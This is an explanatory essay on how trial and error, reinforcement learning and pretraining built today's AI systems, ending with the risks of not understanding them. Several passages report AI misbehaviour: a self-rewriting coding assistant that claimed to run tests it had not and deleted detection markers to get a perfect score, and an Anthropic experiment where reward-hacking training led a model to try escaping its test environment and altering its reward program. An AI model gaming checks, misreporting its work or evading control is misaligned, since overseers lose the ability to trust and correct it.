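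This history is strong evidence that designers can leave much of what they know about a subject out of their programs. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each of Sutton's examples had a fairly clear score, such as who won the game or whether the program recognised words correctly. People also often had to supply the right answers.

Sutton still wants researchers to understand the process, but he thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wants them to let the process find the mechanism.

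### Learning from experience

Programs that practised in simulators mastered Go, poker and several video games, but Silver and Sutton (2025) concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this success did not carry over to open-ended problems with poorly defined rewards. Training on human text then gave AI systems a much wider range of abilities, though Silver and Sutton think the systems also lost the ability to discover their own knowledge.

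In one thought experiment, a program learns to reason as people did at a particular time. It might explain a physical event by appealing to spirits if that time were five thousand years ago, or by using Newton's mechanics if it were three hundred years ago. People got past each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

Silver and Sutton want programs to learn continuously, over months or years, from the consequences of their own actions. They would score the programs by measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for example, a second network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score. That combination would be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction.

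A program can earn a high score without doing what people wanted. For example, a Spanish tutoring program rewarded for exam results might teach tricks for passing the exam. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and adjust the reward, as they do when other people game a system, but admit that the result may not be perfect. Their plan therefore still relies on someone who can tell better results from worse ones.

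It can also be hard to tell from a measurement what caused it to change. Silver and Sutton suggest that a program trying to reduce global warming could use carbon dioxide levels as its reward. But those levels change slowly and depend on the actions of billions of people, so the program could hardly tell from them whether one of its decisions had helped. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real experience takes time and that this may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

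Silver and Sutton's claim that systems built on human data can't go beyond existing human knowledge needs qualifying. The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from companies that first train their models on human text. Silver and Sutton could reasonably reply that later reinforcement learning made the refutation possible, but that would mean human text can be a useful starting point for discovery.

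### Two lessons from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in 2017 about how much to infer from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. This continued their debate about "foom", the idea that one AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better without it. He took this as evidence that a simple, general design can matter more than accumulated knowledge. He was also struck by how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without improving their own design.

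Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But people had spent centuries learning the same closed system, and AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass what they had learned.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that did one job superhumanly well. Computers already had many of these, including methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and all of them together had come nowhere near human-level AI. Software that does many different things usually combines simple tools in very complicated ways. So he thought that another good tool was weak evidence about whether a broad system could be simple, and that the complexity of the human brain was better evidence. He had estimated from past progress that human-level AI might take centuries.

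In 2017 Hanson had the better argument about how much one program's success could prove. A reader suggested that a fairer test was whether AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Since then, much of the progress towards general AI has come from training single large networks. This supports Yudkowsky's view of simple designs, and Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. But those networks got their wide range of abilities from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without.

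### Proofs and programs

Trial and error has also worked outside board games, especially where a computer can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A language model suggests steps and a tree search explores them, much as AlphaZero explores moves. AlphaProof learns from each proof that Lean verifies.

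Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more. DeepMind had another model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean so that AlphaProof would have enough to practise on. AlphaProof also produced variations on the hardest problems, which gave it easier versions to train on.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. General AI models have since gone further.

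Lean checks whether a proof is correct, and the result is as clear as checkmate, so AlphaProof had one of the most important advantages of a board game. But Lean can't test whether a theorem is interesting or whether its proof explains anything. AlphaProof also started with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero, partly from pretraining on text and code.

In 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and writes another program to score the results. Language models propose changes, the system runs each new version, and the best ones become the basis for further changes. This is a form of evolution, but its mutations are better informed than Thompson's random bit flips because the models have learned from a great deal of human code.

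AlphaEvolve was applied to problems where people already knew how to measure an improvement but not how to achieve one. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 7 × 7 = 49. On more than fifty open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

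### Can trial and error improve the learner?

A researcher who wants to avoid designing a mind might also let trial and error find the learning method. Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues tried this in a 2025 *Nature* paper. Reinforcement learning systems need a rule for turning experience into changes to their weights, and people had always designed the best rules. Oh's team had a second network produce the rule instead.

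Many learners used this rule while playing 57 Atari games. An outer process then calculated how changes to the second network would affect the learners' rewards, and adjusted that network by gradient descent. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on those games, including MuZero's. Leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of results, its average score was nearly fourteen times as far above random play as a human tester's. It also worked well in games not used to develop it.

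The feedback came from scores in games that people had designed. The researchers also designed the learners' networks and the outer process, and chose what kinds of information the rule could use. But they didn't specify what some of the rule's internal predictions should mean, and had to investigate those afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that, as Clune expected, learning can replace the manual design of learning methods, though someone still has to understand the outer process well enough to set it up.

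The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting programming assistant, got its feedback from software tests. Without its archive of earlier versions, its score reached only 23 per cent instead of 50. Many good versions descended from ones that had looked unpromising.

The same project also showed how a search can raise its score without solving the problem. The assistant sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't, so the researchers set it to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in its records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. They noticed because they could read the code and knew what the score was meant to measure.

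### Models that set their own problems

Outside games, a learner usually has no equal opponent, but a language model can sometimes both set problems and solve them. In Absolute Zero, a method that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere published in 2025, one model invents programming problems and tries to solve them. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

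When the model sets a problem, its reward depends on how often it can then solve it. If it never succeeds, the reward for setting the problem is zero. Otherwise:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

A problem that the model solves in two attempts out of eight scores 0.75, while one that it solves every time scores zero. This scoring favours problems that are hard but solvable, much as self-play provides an opponent of the right strength.

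The researchers supplied only one example, a trivial program that returned its input, yet training raised a medium-sized model's average score on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6, and on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1. The model had practised only on code, so its improvement in mathematics suggests that a system may not need a separate way of checking answers for every skill. But the "zero" in the name refers only to this later training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code, which probably helped it connect the two subjects.

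Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, tried something similar with questions about the world. Their model receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches a collection of documents for facts it can use to write a difficult question with that answer. It then searches again to answer its own question, without being shown the documents it used. It earns a reward both for writing questions it fails to answer and for answering questions correctly.

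The obvious way for a model to cheat is to ask a question with no correct answer. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first checked whether the model could answer the question when it had the original documents. But a model that had read five biographies could still pass this check by asking who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five but impossible for someone who doesn't know which people the question refers to. Lu and colleagues made such questions less likely to pass by adding four unrelated documents to the check.

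With self-play, one model's average score across seven sets of questions rose from 41.5 to 49.5 per cent. It reached 44.2 per cent when trained only to answer questions and 41.7 per cent when trained only to set them. When the question-setter did not keep improving, the answerer soon mastered the questions and then began to do worse on some outside tests. So self-play can create suitable challenges outside games, too.

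The gains depended heavily on the model's earlier training. A model with no training in following instructions rose from 22.3 to 48.7 per cent, but one that others had already trained to search rose only from 53.9 to 55.7. Much of the largest gain may therefore have come from learning to use the search tool. The answers came from existing public datasets, the documents from Wikipedia, and another language model judged whether each answer was right, although Lu and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision.

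### Starting without human text

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying to test the analogy much more directly. It says in a statement carried by Morningstar, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, that it wants its "superlearner" to discover everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin, writing for one of its investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company will use no pretraining or imitation. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton praised in 2025, was less strict because it started with human proofs.

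The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn calls the largest seed investment in Europe to date. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, including Oh, who will run its reinforcement learning, and two others who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. These announcements show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

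Even a superlearner would need an environment, which somebody would have to choose or build. It might also be hard to say whether such a system had learned without human knowledge. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. By the same reasoning, a program could learn from experience by talking to people or reading their books. It would then learn much of what a language model learns, in a different way.

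If Ineffable built a system that could do the full range of intellectual work without taking its knowledge from people, that would settle much of the argument. AlphaZero's success supports the narrower conclusion that people can build a system that exceeds their own knowledge if the system can make enough attempts and a computer can reliably judge them. Work on proofs and programs extends that conclusion well beyond board games. But a mind also has to decide which problems are worth solving, and nobody has yet written a program that can reliably judge those decisions.

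## How were today's general AI systems built, and how much of it was trial and error?

The AI systems that now come closest to a general mind all started with human text, which Ineffable Intelligence wants to do without. Their makers pretrain a network on that text, then refine it with examples, preferences and practice on tasks with checkable answers. Most leading companies keep the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that covers every stage.

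### Predicting what people wrote

The network is usually a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The passage shows which token did come next, and the training program calculates:

loss = −log (probability the network gave to that token)

A network that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a probability of 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

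DeepSeek's pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to finish it.

The engineers specified the network's layout, the loss, the training text and many settings, such as the step size, but no grammar, facts or methods of reasoning. The network learned these because they help with prediction. For example, a network that can multiply will predict what follows "17 × 24 =" better than one that has learned only that a number usually comes next.

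The engineers understood the process and had an exact score. But the score measured prediction, and they wanted a system that could answer questions and solve problems. They had no theory showing that better prediction would lead to these abilities. Deutsch's best argument was that engineers couldn't identify in advance a score that leads towards a mind. Researchers found by trying that a lower prediction loss brings many other abilities, which makes prediction the best candidate for such a score so far.

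Learning to predict text teaches a network so much largely because the text contains what people worked out over thousands of years, including calculus, court judgments, repair manuals and arguments about all of them. The network doesn't have to rediscover this material. Pretraining is therefore very unlike development from minimal instruction. DeepSeek's model may even have learned from other AI systems, since the company noticed that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

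### Examples and preferences

A pretrained network continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because both occur on web pages. Developers therefore train it on examples of good replies, using the same loss as in pretraining.

They can also use preferences, which help when it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

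probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 per cent. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers that score highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from a 175-billion-weight model that had only learned to predict text.

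At this stage, developers understand the goal much as the sheepdog breeder did. They can pick the better of two answers without being able to define "better", and the reward model only roughly captures their judgment. To build its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek used one of its earlier models, instead of people, to compare pairs of answers. The model judged each pair four times, in varying order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs where the difference was clear. When DeepSeek trained for too long against such a reward model, the language model learned to score well without giving better answers. The company therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

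### Reasoning without worked examples

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer itself. DeepSeek used this to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and saw no worked examples in between. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It gives a reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.
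3. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. Gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Leaving aside the format reward, suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a bigger effect.

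DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong American school students. After about 5.3 million attempts at practice questions, the model's accuracy on a single try had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When it answered each problem many times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent.

The engineers told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but not how to reason. During training, its reasoning got much longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. The engineers still influenced this process by doubling the maximum length of an attempt late in training, and the scores jumped.

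DeepSeek calls this "pure" reinforcement learning, but the term describes only the last stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, much of it with the reasoning written out. From that text, the model learned to produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could select from, and it could solve about one competition problem in six before that last stage began.

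R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples, preference training and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the competition, hardly better than R1-Zero. But on AlpacaEval, a test of how good general answers seem to a judge, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero scored 24.7. So training on checkable problems had produced most of the mathematical skill, and people's examples and preferences had made the model usable.

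### New abilities or old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this kind of training creates no new ability. They measured "pass@k", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems in a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 92 per cent. After training, it solves one problem 60 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 30 per cent, while its pass@256 has fallen to 50 per cent.

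Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the pretrained models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, the pretrained version of a model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained version could.

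To check whether lucky guesses explained this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of these, the pretrained model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that a small model could learn to solve new problems by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. They concluded that imitation can add new patterns of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at using the patterns it already has.

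A model might get stuck because it fails every attempt at a problem. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, every reward in the group then equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The typing monkey had the same trouble without partial credit. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. When the researchers also gave a model written solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of its ability, and repeated this over three rounds, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points.

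In another study, reinforcement learning produced strategies that look new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network on an artificial language in which they could check every step. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The hardest problems took too many steps to fit within the permitted length, and the pretrained network solved none on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had combined the rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them on other problems.

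Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that the two sets of results are compatible. They pretrained a network on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the network more reliable but didn't increase the number it could solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, extended its range, even to problems with 15 to 20. The network also needed some pretraining on problems set in a new context before reinforcement learning could build on them. It was enough for these problems to make up 1 per cent of pretraining, but 0.1 per cent was too little.

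Researchers still disagree about how much a model must already be able to do before trial and error can improve it. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model trained on two-part problems learned to solve longer ones, while a model that could solve each part but had never been trained on them combined did not improve at all. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no general answer, because the answer depends on what the pretrained model can already do.

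The claim that the abilities were "already there" can also mean very little, because a language model gives some probability to every possible string of text, including every proof. AlphaZero's random network likewise gave some chance to every brilliant move before training, but people still credit training with teaching it to play. Training that could be called sharpening can still make a practically impossible task routine. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time.

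Yue and colleagues' results still matter to anyone who hopes that trial and error could be enough on its own. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that an untrained language model would almost never earn a reward, because there are so many things it could write. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even random games end with a winner, whereas random text almost never contains a proof. In practice, language models have started by learning from people's writing.

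### How designers choose a design

Each of these stages has settings that somebody must choose, and researchers mostly choose them by experiment. The best-known guide is a set of "scaling laws". Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For computing power, the relation was roughly:

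loss ∝ 1 ÷ (computing power)^0.05

Ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The exact width and depth of the network made little difference over a wide range.

These laws gave companies a reason to spend enormous sums on larger models, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that such hopes had no justification. But researchers found the number 0.05 by measurement, not by deriving it from a theory of intelligence, and the laws predict the loss, not which abilities will appear. Measurements can also mislead. Kaplan and colleagues advised training very large models on fairly little text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers ran more experiments and concluded that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Their model with 70 billion weights beat one with 280 billion that was trained with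 about the same computing power.

Researchers choose the parts of a network in much the same way. In an ordinary layer, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. In a "gated" layer, each unit calculates two totals and multiplies them, so that one can control how much of the other gets through. Noam Shazeer tried several versions of the gated layer at Google in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and found that they worked better than ordinary layers. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many leading models now use one of his versions.

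*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) shows this kind of selection on a larger scale. Google researchers trained dozens of variants of the Transformer in the same way. The standard design ended with a loss of 1.865. One of Shazeer's gated versions reached 1.807, while another change to the same function made the loss worse, at 1.967. A design found by an automated evolutionary search also did worse than the standard one in this test, at 1.890. Most of the changes brought no real improvement, although someone had expected each of them to help.

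Six years after Shazeer's remark, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for gating's success as poorly understood. To explain that success, it examines how gating affects the course of training.

### Is machine learning alchemy?

Researchers argued openly about this way of working in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real advances in metalwork, dyes and glass, but he worried about health care and other areas relying on methods that nobody could explain. He quoted an engineer whose network's error rate had risen from under 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent after another team changed how the software rounded numbers.

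Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He compared insisting on methods with good theory to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, this attitude had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade, though experiments showed they worked.

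They disagreed less than this suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had meant "alchemy" as a name for a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that "math for math's sake" wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers see why a method worked.

LeCun's point about neural networks is strong, and it has become stronger since he made it. If the field had waited for a theory, it would have no language models. But his aeroplane example also supports Rahimi, because the Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests were the kind of simple experiment Rahimi wanted.

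### The theory that designers did have

Some of the main ingredients of language models came from mathematics, not from trying things at random. Gradient descent relies on calculus. The prediction loss comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, under which a network gets the lowest average loss by giving each token its true probability. Reinforcement learning on whole answers relies on a result that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

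slope of the expected reward = average of (reward × slope of the log-probability of the answer)

This lets engineers improve a model when they can check an answer but can't say which word in it was wrong.

Theory also settled some smaller choices. A Transformer calculates how much attention one token should give another by multiplying two lists of d numbers pair by pair and adding the results. If the numbers vary independently with a typical size of 1, the total has a typical size of √d. For long lists, the totals become so large that learning nearly stops, so the designers divided them by √d, a correction they could work out on paper.

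Shazeer was varying an idea, gating, that someone else had already partly understood. In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used gates to deal with a problem Hochreiter had analysed mathematically, in which the signal for adjusting the weights fades as it passes back through many steps.

This knowledge is mostly about the process, with a little about the mechanism. It explains how to make a network learn, but not what it will learn or why the trained network can write a sonnet. The builders of language models therefore knew much more than the sheepdog breeder, but they had no theory of intelligence.

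### What the systems could do by the end of 2026

R1 already did better than 96 per cent of human competitors in programming contests. The clearest evidence of later systems' progress is in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released about 700 results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this period the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

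On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and these determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, then for any number x above a few thousand, the formula's error is less than:

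√x × ln x ÷ 8π

For a million, this limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he says he chose the direction at the start. He knew of two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards the equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. An older proof for the simpler setting relies on a function being zero many times at the same point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude instead used a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested how long it should be. Alpöge says that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

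The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The day after the announcement, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. They also confirmed that the theorem at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis.

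Like Thompson's scorer, Lean checks attempts without containing a solution. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only those that pass the check are kept. The resulting proof, like Thompson's circuit, works although nobody yet understands it. Alpöge admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". An attempt to write the proof out for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages.

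Many mathematicians were unhappy about this. Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, objected that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Terence Tao acknowledged the progress but told reporters, according to The New Indian Express, that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically". He compared the method to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land bare.

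These complaints are about the proof as it stood in its first weeks, and they may not last. James Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Researchers are trying to extract shorter explanations from the code. They may find a new idea in it, as the grandmasters did in AlphaZero's games, or a huge number of familiar ideas that nobody had the patience to combine. Tao had expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds.

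No one had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. Alpöge used an unreleased model, and Anthropic has not explained how much of its skill came from each stage of training. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates skills or sharpens existing ones, but either way the result was knowledge that people did not have.

### Does this amount to a human-level mind?

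People who define general intelligence by what a system can do have the strongest case for saying yes. Researchers made that claim in *Nature* early in 2026, before any of these proofs. Yudkowsky said that proving the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything someone can test, including building better AI.

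The reliance on testing also raises doubts about how general these systems are. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same models could struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Proving theorems, however many, would not satisfy a definition that requires a system to do most human jobs or to match a well-educated adult across the board.

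DeepSeek's model looks less impressive under Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns. By one common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of twelve. The model learned from roughly a hundred thousand times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model also knows far more than any child, but a person plainly learns more from each sentence.

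Deutsch judges a system by whether it can create explanations and choose its own problems. Riemann posed the hypothesis and Alpöge chose the approach, so the proof is not evidence that Claude can choose its own problems. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly objects that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't make one Riemann". It is harder to judge whether Claude created an explanation. Deutsch would not count a proof that shows only that something is true, and mathematicians can't tell whether this one also shows why until they have worked through its 17 million lines.

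## What do builders lose if they do not understand what they have built?

Mathematicians could trust a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood it if the proof checker Lean had verified every line. But Lean can't check medical advice or a plan for running a power station. Anyone who uses an AI system for such work needs to be able to predict what it will do, correct it when it goes wrong and judge how far to rely on it. People can build the system without being able to do any of these things.

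In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg compares building a language model to growing a tomato plant. A gardener plants the seed, waters it and pulls up the weeds without knowing how the plant works. But gardeners can predict a good deal about tomatoes, because people have grown them for centuries and each plant closely resembles its parents. AI developers have had only months with their newest model, and they deliberately make the next one different. So even if ignorant builders might succeed in building something, as Yudkowsky concedes, his 2008 complaint that they can't predict a good outcome still holds.

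### What a score leaves open

Suppose a hospital trains a program to choose doses of a drug. The right dose is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and every patient in the training data is an adult weighing at least 50 kilograms. The program might learn rule A, which multiplies the weight by 2, or rule B, which does the same but never gives less than 100 milligrams.

| Patient's weight | Right dose | Rule A | Rule B |
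|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| 80 kg | 160 mg | 160 mg | 160 mg |
| 10 kg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 100 mg |

Both rules get a perfect score in training, but rule B would give a small child five times the right dose. Someone who could read the rule would spot the danger immediately, but someone who sees only the doses would have to think of checking the dose for a small child.

Usually far more than two rules fit the data. For example, a program might read a form with 20 yes-or-no questions and give a single yes-or-no answer. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. If training covers a million of them, 48,576 are left, and 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules get a perfect score in training but give different answers on the remaining forms. Since these rules all have the same score, which one the program learns depends on the learning method's built-in biases.

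Testing can still justify a lot of trust. If a program made a serious mistake in one case out of every 1,000, its chance of getting through 3,000 randomly chosen cases without one would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

A hospital that tested a program on 3,000 cases and saw no serious mistakes could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, even without knowing how the program works. This holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases it will be used on later. If all 3,000 patients were adults, the hospital would learn nothing about the program's mistakes with children, just as nobody could see KataGo's trouble with rings from its record of wins.

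Rewards can also change behaviour well outside the tasks where developers give them. *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, published by ITmedia, describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack computer systems and alter the program that calculated its rewards. It had done nothing comparable before this training. Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws, but when it reviewed the tasks it was using to train its models in 2026, it found that more than 10 per cent allowed cheating, were broken or had the wrong settings.

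### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a much sillier surprise. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in an analysis of ChatGPT's verbal habits, which found that mentions of goblins had risen by 175 per cent and of gremlins by 52 per cent.

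Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI found the first clue to the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the company and some users noticed an even bigger increase. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". While training the model for this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

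A model would have earned the same reward for its Nerdy answers whether it used creature metaphors only in that personality or everywhere. The reward therefore did not determine how the model would behave in other modes, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to them. OpenAI switched off the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. GPT-5.5 still tended to mention goblins in early testing, and OpenAI added a line about them to the standing instructions for Codex, its coding assistant.

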